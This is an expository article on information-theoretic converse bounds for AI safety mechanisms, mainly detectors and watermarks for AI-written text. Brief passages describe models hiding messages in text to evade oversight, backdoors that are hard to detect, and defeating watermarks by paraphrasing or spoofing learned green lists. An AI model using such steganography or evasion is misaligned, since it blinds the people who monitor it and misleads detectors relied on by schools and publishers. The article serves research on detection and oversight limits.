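# Information-Theoretic Limits on AI Safety Mechanisms: What Converse Bounds Prove and When They Are Vacuous

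## What a converse bound is and how one is proved

Information-theoretic limits on AI safety mechanisms are theorems about the best performance any such mechanism could reach. A safety mechanism here is a procedure for finding, preventing or undoing harm from an AI system, such as a detector of machine-written text, a monitor that checks a model's output for signs of trouble, a test a model must pass before release, or an algorithm that removes a training document's influence from a finished model. All of these draw conclusions from limited evidence. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematical theory of storing and transmitting messages, provides ways to measure how much the evidence reveals. Researchers can sometimes use such a measurement to prove that no procedure, including those not yet invented, can have an error rate below a certain figure.

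Theorems of this kind are called converse bounds. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use the term for "algorithm-independent impossibility results", most of which give a minimum number of samples that a statistician needs. The limit can also be a minimum error rate or a cap on an attacker's chance of success.

A converse bound is a claim about every possible method, which makes it much stronger than a report that one method failed. If a university tries out a text detector and it misclassifies a third of the essays, that result applies only to that detector, and next year's product may do better. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) points out that producing a better method and proving that it works is enough to show that one exists, while showing that none exists requires a statement about all methods.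 Since nobody can check them one at a time, the proof exhibits situations that call for different answers but produce nearly the same observations. Any rule for turning observations into answers must then go wrong in at least one of those situations.

The counterpart of a converse bound is an achievability result, which proves that a particular method reaches a given level. In a guessing game, for example, one player picks a number between one and a million at random, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The achievability result is that halving the range each time finds the number within 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The converse comes from counting patterns of answers. Ten answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and the guesser names one number per pattern, so no strategy with ten questions can be right more than about 0.1% of the time. With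 19 questions the limit is about 52%. Together, the two results show that 20 is the fewest questions that guarantee a correct guess.

Scarlett and Cevher distinguish converse bounds for the minimax setting, where a method must do well on every possible case, from those for the Bayesian setting, where only its average performance under some prior distribution counts. A minimax converse guarantees that every method has some bad case, but that case may never come up in practice.

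### Measures of uncertainty and difference

All the definitions use the same invented example. An auditor has a single transcript from an AI system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A warning sign appears in 10% of transcripts from safe systems and 40% of transcripts from unsafe ones.

The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain an unknown quantity X is. It is the average of log(1/p) over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities p. The unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The auditor's initial uncertainty about the system is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

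Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If the warning sign is present, the probability that the system is unsafe rises from 50% to 80%, and the remaining entropy is 0.722 bits. If the sign is absent, the probability falls to 40%, and the remaining entropy is 0.971 bits. The sign appears a quarter of the time, so the average remaining entropy is 0.909 bits. The initial entropy was 1 bit, so the transcript provides 0.091 bits of information about whether the system is safe.

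The other measures compare two probability distributions directly. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Here the event "the sign is present" has probability 0.1 under one and 0.4 under the other, so TV = 0.3. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same observation.

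The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio P/Q. It is not symmetric. The divergence of the unsafe distribution from the safe one is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311 nats, while the divergence of the safe distribution from the unsafe one is 0.226 nats. KL divergence is convenient because, unlike TV, it adds up over independent observations, so ten independent transcripts have ten times the divergence of one.

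Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable parameter α, the order. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define it as

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P^α Q^(1−α),

and show that it never decreases as α grows. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. At infinite order it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q anywhere. For the unsafe distribution relative to the safe one, the values are 0.311 at order 1, 0.693 at order 2 and ln 4 = 1.386 at infinite order. High orders give more weight to the rare observation that gives a great deal away, which is why differential privacy, a guarantee that one training record changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, puts its cap there.

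Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), connects KL divergence, which is additive, to total variation, which governs error rates. The constants differ between sources. Van Erven and Harremoës use a total variation twice as large as the one defined above, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* proves a weaker version of the inequality without the factor of two.

### The two-point method

The simplest converse argument concerns just two situations. Let P₀ be the distribution of the evidence when the system is safe and P₁ its distribution when the system is unsafe. Any test amounts to a set R of observations on which the auditor raises the alarm. The false-alarm rate is P₀(R), the missed-detection rate is 1 − P₁(R), and their sum is

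1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁),

because TV is by definition the largest value that the bracket can take. If both situations are equally likely, the average error is half the sum. No test can therefore have an average error below (1 − TV)/2. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supplies the achievability half: the test that raises the alarm whenever the observation is more probable under P₁ than under P₀ attains this figure exactly.

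In the auditor's case, the bound is (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35. The best rule is to call the system unsafe when the sign is present, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and misses 60% of unsafe systems. The quantity 1 − TV is the overlap between the two distributions, and only more or different evidence can reduce it, not a better algorithm.

The exact TV is harder to calculate with more transcripts, so authors usually bound it using KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality. This bound can be considerably looser. The figures below assume independent transcripts and use the smaller of the two KL divergences.

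| Transcripts | Error of the best possible test | Lower bound through Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 0.209 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 0.142 | −0.005 |

With nine transcripts, every test still errs at least 14% of the time, but Pinsker's inequality gives a negative lower bound on the error rate, which is true but useless.

The method is widely used because estimation problems can be reduced to testing problems, a reduction that statisticians associate with Lucien Le Cam. To show that a number is hard to estimate, one picks two possible values that are far enough apart that a good estimate would distinguish them, but close enough together that the data hardly do. An accurate estimator would yield an accurate test between the two values, so if no accurate test exists, no accurate estimator does either. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of n draws from a bell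 curve whose mean is either 0 or 1/n. With a standard deviation of 1 and n = 100, the total KL divergence is 0.005 nats, TV is at most 0.05, and every test has an average error of at least 47.5%.

A recent application concerns customers who use a language model (a program that has learned to generate text) through a company's interface and want to know whether the company has swapped the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares two cases. In one, both the earlier and the later model answer a query with word a or word b, with equal probability. In the other, the later model always answers a. If nothing has changed, n answers from the later model are all a with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so TV = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the false-alarm and missed-detection rates of any detector must add up to at least 2⁻ⁿ. The paper also proves an upper bound on the missed-detection rate of its own test.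 For this pair of cases, with n answers from each model, that bound is also 2⁻ⁿ. With three queries, the converse requires the two error rates to add up to at least 12.5%, which is a real restriction. With twenty, the minimum is about one in a million, which is too small to matter to a customer who can send that many queries.

### Fano's inequality

Many tasks involve more than two possibilities. Let V be a secret that takes one of M values, G somebody's guess at it, and Pₑ the probability that the guess is wrong. Fano's inequality comes from asking how much uncertainty about V remains once G is known. There is, to begin with, the question whether the guess is right, which carries an uncertainty of at most h(Pₑ), where h is the entropy of a coin with that bias. If the guess is right, nothing further remains. If it is wrong, V is one of the other M − 1 values, and the uncertainty is at most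 log(M − 1). Weighting the second case by its probability gives

H(V|G) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log(M − 1).

When all M values are equally likely, H(V|G) equals log M − I(V;G). Replacing h(Pₑ) by its maximum, log 2, and M − 1 by M then leads to the simple form that most papers quote:

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(V;G) + log 2) / log M.

The denominator, log M, is the initial uncertainty about the secret, and I(V;G) is the information the guess gives about it. A guesser can be right almost every time only if I(V;G) is close to log M.

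### The data-processing inequality

As it stands, Fano's inequality contains the mutual information between the secret and the guess, and that depends on the guesser's method. A converse bound has to hold for all methods. The step that removes the dependence is the data-processing inequality: if the guesser learns about V only through some observation Y, then

I(V;G) ≤ I(V;Y).

Knowing Y in addition to G cannot increase the uncertainty about V, so H(V|G) ≥ H(V|G,Y). Since G carries no information about V beyond what Y carries, H(V|G,Y) = H(V|Y). Subtracting both sides from H(V) gives I(V;G) ≤ I(V;Y). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version for divergences, in which discarding part of an observation cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. TU Berlin's online textbook chapter *Fundamental Inequalities* describes this inequality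 and Fano's as the main tools of converse proofs.

The bound depends on the condition "only through Y". If a monitor that supposedly reads only transcripts also has access to server logs, a bound on the information in the transcripts no longer limits the monitor. The bound has to be recalculated with the logs included in Y.

The remaining step is to bound I(V;Y). Scarlett and Cevher show that if the observations are independent given V, their joint information about V is at most the sum of their individual amounts. Each of the auditor's transcripts carries 0.091 bits. An error rate of 5% between two equally likely cases requires at least 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits, so the auditor needs at least eight transcripts. This bound is correct but loose, since the best test in the table above still has a 14% error rate after nine transcripts.

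Sometimes a processing step is noisy enough to destroy a definite share of the information. A strong data-processing inequality puts a number on the loss. For a noisy channel W and a reference input distribution p, *Information causality does not single out the set of quantum correlations* (2026) defines the contraction coefficient

η(W, p) = the largest possible value of KL(Wq‖Wp) / KL(q‖p), over all input distributions q,

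where Wq is the output distribution that q produces. The ordinary inequality guarantees that η is at most 1, and a value strictly below 1 makes the inequality strong. For a channel that flips a fair bit 10% of the time, η is 0.64, so that after ten such channels in a row little more than 1% of the original information can survive. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) applies the same idea to machine-learning algorithms that add noise at each training step.

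### The rate-distortion function

The last tool concerns storage. Suppose a memory of limited size has to hold a body of data, and some errors in recall are tolerable. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per item that must be kept if the average error is to stay at or below D. Formally it is a minimum of mutual information:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of producing a reconstruction X̂ whose expected error is at most D.

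One of the six parts of Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) covers this and related subjects. The converse follows from tools already introduced. A memory of B bits has an entropy of at most B, so it carries at most B bits of information about the data. By the data-processing inequality, the reconstruction carries no more information about the data than the memory does. By the definition of R, a reconstruction of n independent items with average error D must carry at least nR(D) bits. Hence B ≥ nR(D).

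For fair random bits, where D is the fraction recovered incorrectly, Fano's inequality for two values gives R(D) = 1 − h(D). Compressing a million such bits into half a million therefore leaves at least 11% of them wrong. The naive scheme of keeping the first half and guessing the rest gets 25% wrong. Shannon proved that codes over long blocks can get arbitrarily close to 11%, so the converse has a matching achievability result here too.

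### Informative and vacuous bounds

A theorem can be correct without ruling out any possible outcome. Fano's inequality, for example, can easily go from giving a useful bound to giving a vacuous one.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, consider an identity number of ten digits in the training text of a language model. An attacker examines the trained model and tries to name the number. There are M = 10¹⁰ possibilities, and if all are equally likely the attacker starts with ln M = 23.03 nats of uncertainty. Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that the model leaks at most 11.5 nats about the number. The simple form gives

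Pₑ ≥ 1 − (11.5 + 0.693) / 23.03 ≈ 0.47.

Any attacker will name the wrong number at least 47% of the time. Using the full form of the inequality changes this bound by less than 0.0001. The bound is informative because nothing else rules out an attack that always succeeds.

It is also nearly the best bound provable from the leakage alone. A model that reveals the whole number half the time and nothing otherwise leaks about 11.5 nats on average, and the attacker's error is 50%. A second model that always reveals only the first five digits leaks the same amount, but the attacker must guess the other five and fails 99,999 times in 100,000. Mutual information does not distinguish the two models, so a lower bound on error that uses only mutual information cannot exceed the first model's 50%. Fano's simple form is similarly weak in the guessing game at the start, where ten questions and a million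 numbers give an error of at least 45%, while plain counting gave 99.9%. Scarlett and Cevher list this weakness at finite sample sizes among the inequality's main limitations.

When M = 2, the denominator becomes ln 2 and the simple form reduces to Pₑ ≥ −I/ln 2, which is zero when nothing leaks and negative otherwise. Scarlett and Cevher call it "meaningless" in this setting. An error rate is never negative, so the bound rules nothing out, which makes it vacuous. This happens because of the simplification. The full form, applied to the auditor's single transcript with its 0.091 bits, gives an error of at least 0.324, not far below the true optimum of 0.35.

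Whether a bound is informative or vacuous depends on the system it is applied to as well as on the theorem. If the attacker already knows that the ten-digit number belongs to one of 100 customers, the initial uncertainty is only 4.6 nats, and a permitted leak of 11.5 nats is more than enough to identify the customer with certainty. The model and the cap on leakage are unchanged, but the guarantee of 47% no longer holds because it assumed that all 10¹⁰ numbers were equally likely.

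### Limits on defenders and limits on attackers

The same mathematics applies whoever is guessing, but the implications for safety depend on whether the guesser is a defender or an attacker. The auditor with one transcript is a defender, so the 35% floor on the auditor's error is bad for safety, because some unsafe systems will get through or some safe ones will be held back whatever the auditor does. The person trying to extract the identity number is an attacker, so the 47% floor is a safety guarantee. It covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing a model against known attacks does not.

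A lower bound on error is loose when it is below the true minimum. If the error is an attacker's, the system is safer than the proof shows, and a cautious operator loses little by relying on the bound. If it is a defender's, the defender's position is worse than the theorem suggests, so a vacuous bound on a detector gives no reason to think that detection will work.

Constructing one hard pair of cases is enough to prove a minimax limit on a defender, but a guarantee against attackers requires a cap on leakage that holds for the actual system. Failed attacks cannot establish that cap. It has to come from how the developer trained the model. Guo and colleagues get theirs from differentially private training, where the privacy parameter, as they define it, caps the mutual information between the secret and the model.

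Public funders have begun to ask for results of this type. In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, with other governments, companies and philanthropic organisations. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the 60 successful projects range from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science. The awards total over £27 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

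The fund explains its reasoning in an agenda page, UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*. Much of AI oversight depends on people or programs reading what a model writes, including its intermediate reasoning. That oversight fails if the model can hide messages in innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. The fund therefore seeks theoretical bounds on how much natural language can conceal and on how much countermeasures such as paraphrasing would help. It wants both working protocols and impossibility results, so that researchers can concentrate on approaches that have a chance. A companion page, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, adds that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as experiments.

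The same agenda covers the question of when anyone can detect a backdoor, a modification that makes a model misbehave only on a particular trigger input. It cites a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues in which detecting the backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be hard. This limit is computational, since an examiner with unlimited computing power could in principle find the backdoor from evidence in the model. The four tools above apply when the evidence itself is missing, so more computing power would not help.

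## Telling AI-generated text from human text

Detectors of AI-generated text classify a piece of writing as the work of a person or a language model. Schools, publishers and conferences use them to look for undeclared AI use. The detector is a defender, so a lower bound on its error rate is bad for safety. The two-point method gives such a bound. If human and AI texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error below (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. Most of the dispute over whether detection is possible is about how large TV is and how it changes with more text.

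### Perplexity and the length of a text

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, asked how fast the best detector's errors fall as a text gets longer. They treat a text as a sequence of n tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Human tokens follow a distribution P and the model's tokens a distribution Q. The detector keeps its false-alarm rate at a fixed level and tries to miss as little AI text as possible. If the tokens are independent, the missed-detection rate of the best detector is roughly

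exp(−n · KL(P‖Q)).

The evidence that a human wrote a text is the sum of log(P/Q) over its tokens, where P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's. On human text, this sum averages KL(P‖Q) per token. To avoid false alarms, the detector has to pass every text whose evidence per token is close to that average, and the model produces such a text with probability about exp(−n · KL(P‖Q)), where n is the number of tokens.

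The exponent, KL(P‖Q), is closely related to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 15 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. The logarithm of the perplexity is the cross-entropy, which equals H(P) + KL(P‖Q). The entropy of human language, H(P), does not depend on the model, so any reduction in cross-entropy reduces the exponent by the same amount and makes the model's text harder to detect.

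Suppose a perfect model of some kind of writing would have a perplexity of 15, and an actual model has 15.2. The divergence is ln(15.2/15) = 0.0132 nats per token, so the formula gives a missed-detection rate of 1.9% for a text of 300 tokens. If the actual model's perplexity were 16, the rate would be about four in a billion. In practice, nobody knows a perfect model's perplexity, because nobody knows H(P) exactly, but comparing models doesn't require knowing it. If two models have perplexities of 20 and 18 on the same human text, their exponents differ by ln(20/18) = 0.105 nats per token.

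The formula describes how fast the miss rate falls as texts become very long, and it can be far off for a text of ordinary length. If the total evidence in the first example follows a bell curve, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate misses about 31% of the AI texts, while the formula gives 1.9%. The formula is therefore not a converse bound for any particular essay.

The result for independent tokens does not always limit detectors of real text, although Varshney and colleagues suggest that it does because independence makes the test easier. A program that shuffled the words of human essays would match human word frequencies exactly, so a test that ignored word order could not detect it, but any reader could. For dependent tokens, Varshney and colleagues replace the divergence per token with its long-run average, which exists if the statistics of language are stable over time. They also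 try to bound the exponent for an idealised model that learns the frequencies of token sequences from a large training set, but the bound depends on an inequality they leave as a conjecture.

### The AUROC bound

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it as AI-generated if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of AI text caught against the share of human text flagged (the false-alarm rate) across all thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is a common summary of a detector's quality. The AUROC equals the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

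Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The share of AI text caught can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, by the definition of TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The ROC curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV, rises with slope 1 and becomes flat at height 1. The area above this line is a right-angled triangle with two short sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from the unit square leaves 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the bound.

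A total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 between AI and human text caps a detector's AUROC at 0.595, and a TV of 0.2 caps it at 0.68. To reach 0.9, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.55. The inequality behind the proof is often more useful than the AUROC bound. It says that a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV. A school that tolerates 1% false alarms and wants to catch 90% of AI essays therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89. With a TV of 0.1, it can catch at most 11%. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to monitors that read the transcripts of AI agents.

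Sadasivan and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing a case that reaches it. They start with any distribution of human text in which some texts never occur. For a TV of 0.1, their model puts 10% of its probability on texts that no human writes. It never produces the most common human texts, which make up 10% of human writing, and it copies the human probabilities for everything else. The detector scores each text by how unlikely a human is to write it. It catches the texts no human writes without any false alarms, then catches one more percentage point of AI text for each percentage point added to the false alarm rate, so its ROC curve coincides with the bound.

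This proves that no lower cap follows from TV alone. But for other pairs of distributions, even the best detector can fall short of the cap. The auditor's warning sign in the previous section, with probabilities of 10% and 40%, has a TV of 0.3, so the cap is 0.755, but the best possible AUROC is 0.65. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and the cap.

### Collecting more texts

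*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text. Someone investigating a social media account, for example, can read hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the limit on detection depends on the TV between whole collections of posts. This TV approaches 1 as the number of posts increases, as long as the TV for one post, δ, is above zero.

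Their proof uses the definition of TV again. There is some set A of texts into which the model's output falls with a probability δ higher than human text does. The detector counts how many of the n texts are in A and puts its threshold halfway between the two expected counts. A standard inequality for sums of independent events, the Chernoff bound, limits each of the two error rates to exp(−nδ²/2). Hence

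TV over n texts ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2).

With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 texts, the exponent is −5 and the total variation distance is at least 0.987, so the two sources are almost perfectly separable. A single text gives an AUROC of at most 0.595. With fewer than 139 texts, the lower bound on the total variation distance is negative and therefore vacuous.

Chakraborty and colleagues convert this into a sample size by assuming that the best detector always reaches the AUROC cap. For an AUROC of 0.99 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives 530 texts. Since the best detector can fall short of the cap, the safe calculation uses the lower end of the range, 1/2 + TV/2, and gives 921. Their conclusion still holds, with a larger constant. They also call the number a requirement, although the proof only shows that it is sufficient. For example, if 10% of a model's texts contain a phrase that no human uses, δ is again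 0.1, but 38 texts are enough for an AUROC of 0.99.

The independence assumption matters much more than these constants. Suppose a model adopts a style at the start of each account and keeps to it. In nine accounts out of ten it writes exactly as a human would, and in the tenth it writes as no human does. The TV is 0.1 for one post or a thousand, because further posts add no information once the style is clear. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes the general point that a longer text cannot make the best detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero without further assumptions about how the two sources differ.

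Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts. They sort the texts into independent groups, such as topics, and allow a correlation ρ within each group. The extension only works for weak correlations. With groups of ten and δ = 0.1, the inequality in their proof gives no guarantee once ρ exceeds about 0.056, however many texts there are. An investigator can always use just one text per topic, but then 1,000 posts on 100 topics count as only 100 texts, fewer than the 139 needed for the guarantee.

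Sadasivan and colleagues also object on practical grounds that sentences in a document are correlated, a teacher cannot reasonably ask for many essays per assignment, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts. The argument that more samples make detection possible is convincing for accounts that post automatically and at length, but it barely applies to a single essay.

Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support the general direction. They had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continue news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, then trained a simple classifier to detect its output. The classifier's AUROC rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two from the same source. Their estimate of the best possible AUROC also rose, from 58% using single words to 97% using six-word sequences. This second result is weaker evidence because two samples of human writing also share few six-word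 sequences, so a TV computed from raw counts in 500 passages would rise with sequence length even if both samples had the same source.

### Who knows the total variation distance?

All of these bounds require a value for TV, which nobody can compute for real text. The number of possible texts is roughly the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the text's length, so almost every text in a sample occurs only once. Sadasivan and colleagues tried two substitutes. In the first, they generated artificial sequences of three tokens from a known distribution and trained small neural networks on 20,000 of them. The exact TV fell as the networks grew. In the second, they sorted all tokens into five classes and compared the class sequences in GPT-2's output with those in WebText, a collection of web pages. Larger versions of GPT-2 also had smaller TV.

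Replacing tokens with five classes discards information, which by the data-processing inequality cannot increase the TV between the two distributions. The result is therefore a lower bound on the true TV, but a converse bound on detectors needs an upper bound. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, identifies the same problem with classifiers. If a classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of human and AI texts, then TV is at least 2a − 1. A poor classifier does not prove that TV is small, since a better one may exist.

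Computers choose tokens with pseudorandom numbers calculated from a short seed, so for a given prompt a model can produce at most as many texts as there are seeds. A human is extremely unlikely to write any of them, which makes the TV almost 1 and the AUROC bound vacuous. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that to exploit this, a detector would have to recognise the output of the random number generator, which no efficient program can do if the generator is cryptographically secure. They prove that efficient detectors obey the original bound, with the TV calculated for truly random sampling, up to a negligible error. This version of the bound relies partly on computational limits rather than on missing information alone.

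The theorem contains no claim about how models develop, but some authors draw a forecast from it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) describes detection as effective only until models approximate human writing closely enough, and regards that convergence as the goal of training. Training on human text does reduce KL(P‖Q), but the text that reaches a detector comes from a finished product. Schnell points out that the distribution of this text also depends on the prompt, the system instructions, the sampling settings and any later fine-tuning. Developers need not choose any of these to match human writing.

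There is also no single distribution of human text. Garland starts from the fact that a university receives one essay from a student whose writing habits it does not know. Let a fraction w of students write within a distance δ of the AI's output. A detector that catches a share b of AI essays must flag each of these students' own essays with a probability of at least b − δ, so that

average false-alarm rate ≥ w(b − δ).

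With w = 10%, δ = 0.05 and b = 80%, the average false-alarm rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays. If every student's false-alarm rate must instead stay at or below 1%, and the student closest to the AI is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland calls the parameters illustrative and notes that nobody has measured w or δ.

The best-known evidence for such overlap comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell discusses. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary of the essays, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied on low perplexity, which is common in machine text but also in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. The study does not show that the overlap was unavoidable.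 Schnell also cites a 2024 study in which detectors built for essays from a standardised admissions test separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native speakers. Better detectors could apparently use evidence that the first seven did not use.

Measuring distances in a convenient space of text features does not solve the problem either. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used three such distances to predict how much detectors' performance would drop on text from other language models. All three correlated negatively with the drop, although more distant models were expected to be harder to detect.

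### Watermarks

A developer can make detection easier by having the model watermark its text with a hidden statistical signal that a detector can check using a secret key. In a well-known scheme from 2023, the key and the previous token determine how the vocabulary is split into a green and a red list at each step. The model favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. Because the detector has the key as well as the text, the TV in the AUROC bound has to be recalculated for the joint distributions of text and key. This TV can be close to 1 even if AI and human texts alone follow the same distribution, because only the AI's text depends on the key.

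*Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) determined the limit that remains. In its set-up, the model and the detector share a random sequence, which they usually derive from the key. The false-alarm rate must be at most α for any human author, however predictable, and the aim is to miss as few watermarked texts as possible. Let P(x) be the probability that the watermarked model writes the text x.

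Some person might write x every time. To keep that person's false-alarm rate at α or less, the detector may flag x for at most a fraction α of the possible random sequences. Now consider the event that the model writes x and the detector flags it. Its probability cannot exceed P(x), because the model has to write x. It cannot exceed α either, because the random sequence has to be one for which the detector flags x. Adding up over all texts, the share of watermarked text that the detector catches is at most the sum of min(P(x), α). The missed-detection rate is therefore at least

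Σ max(P(x) − α, 0).

If the watermark causes no distortion, P is the model's original distribution. With α = 0.01 and four equally likely texts, each text contributes 0.25 − 0.01 to the minimum miss rate, so any detector misses at least 96% of watermarked texts. With fifty equally likely texts the minimum is 50%, and with a hundred or more it is zero. Low-entropy text, such as a one-word answer, is hard to watermark because the model has little freedom in what it writes. For an essay of several hundred tokens, each possible text normally has a tiny probability, so the bound is vacuous even for an α of one in a million.

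Allowing the watermark to change the model's output distribution lowers the minimum missed-detection rate. If the change may have a total variation distance of up to ε, the model can move up to ε of probability from texts with probability above α to texts below it, and the minimum falls by the amount moved. In the example with four texts and ε = 0.1, it falls from 96% to 86%, provided that at least ten other texts are available to take 0.01 each. If only the four texts are possible, distortion does not help. In practice, distortion lowers quality, because the model sometimes has to give an answer it would otherwise have avoided.

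He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, then asked whether the developer gains anything by also choosing the distribution of the shared random sequence. Their toy example shows how a scheme reaches the limit when that distribution is fixed in advance. A model writes a, b or c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The shared randomness is a number between 0 and 1. The first quarter of the range is assigned to a, the second quarter to b and the next sixth to c. When the number falls in one of these intervals, the model writes that interval's text. When it falls in the remaining third, the model writes a or b, in the proportions needed to restore the original probabilities. The detector flags a text only if the number lies in that text's interval, so it misses one in three of the model's texts, which is the minimum possible.

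Optimising the distribution of the random sequence does not lower the limit. A fixed continuous distribution, as in the example, always allows a scheme that reaches the limit, but a fixed discrete one sometimes does not, because the developer cannot divide its values into intervals of the right size. He and colleagues give the exact conditions. Optimising does make the detector simpler. The optimal detector for a fixed distribution generally requires the model's probability of generating each text, whereas a single fixed rule that does not use these probabilities is enough for an optimised distribution. This helps anyone checking for a watermark without access to the model.

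These optimal schemes work on whole texts, while language models generate one token at a time. The 2024 paper includes a practical version that works token by token and uses a smaller model to approximate the probabilities. In tests with the open models Llama2-13B and Mistral-8×7B, it detected more watermarked text than the methods it was compared with at very low false-alarm rates.

The limit also assumes that the text reaches the detector unchanged. Sadasivan and colleagues had other language models paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave 77% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content. In another experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate the green lists for 181 common words, then used the lists to help people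 write texts that the detector flagged as watermarked. The bound on false alarms assumes that human text is independent of the key, so it does not cover this attack.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Measured error rates show where the converse bounds for text without a watermark are informative. No detector's two error rates can add up to less than 1 − TV, so one minus their sum is a lower bound on TV for the texts in the test.

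Commercial detectors now do very well on ordinary AI text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas in which the commercial detector Pangram had error rates near zero, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to Chicago Booth, all three commercial detectors in that study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, as the theory would suggest. Epoch AI tested the same three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The Decoder reports that the human texts in this test were 495 passages written by 99 authors before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI, Originality.ai flagged 19, and no detector missed more than 0.7% of the AI texts from simple prompts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts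 from GPT-5.3, Gemini-3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

AI revision of human writing is much harder to detect. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined the detector Pangram because the AI conference NeurIPS used it to screen position papers in 2026. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts in the comparison set but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The miss rate also varied strongly with the version of the language model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before AI assistance was common. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the lightly AI-edited versions.

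| Human and AI text compared | False alarms | Missed AI text | Lower bound on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder: older passages, simple prompts (Pangram and GPTZero) | 0% | up to 0.7% | 0.993 |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*: older abstracts, light AI edits (Pangram) | 0% | 36% | 0.64 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*: abstracts, AI rewrites (Pangram) | 0.02% | 26.5–45.2% | 0.55–0.73 |

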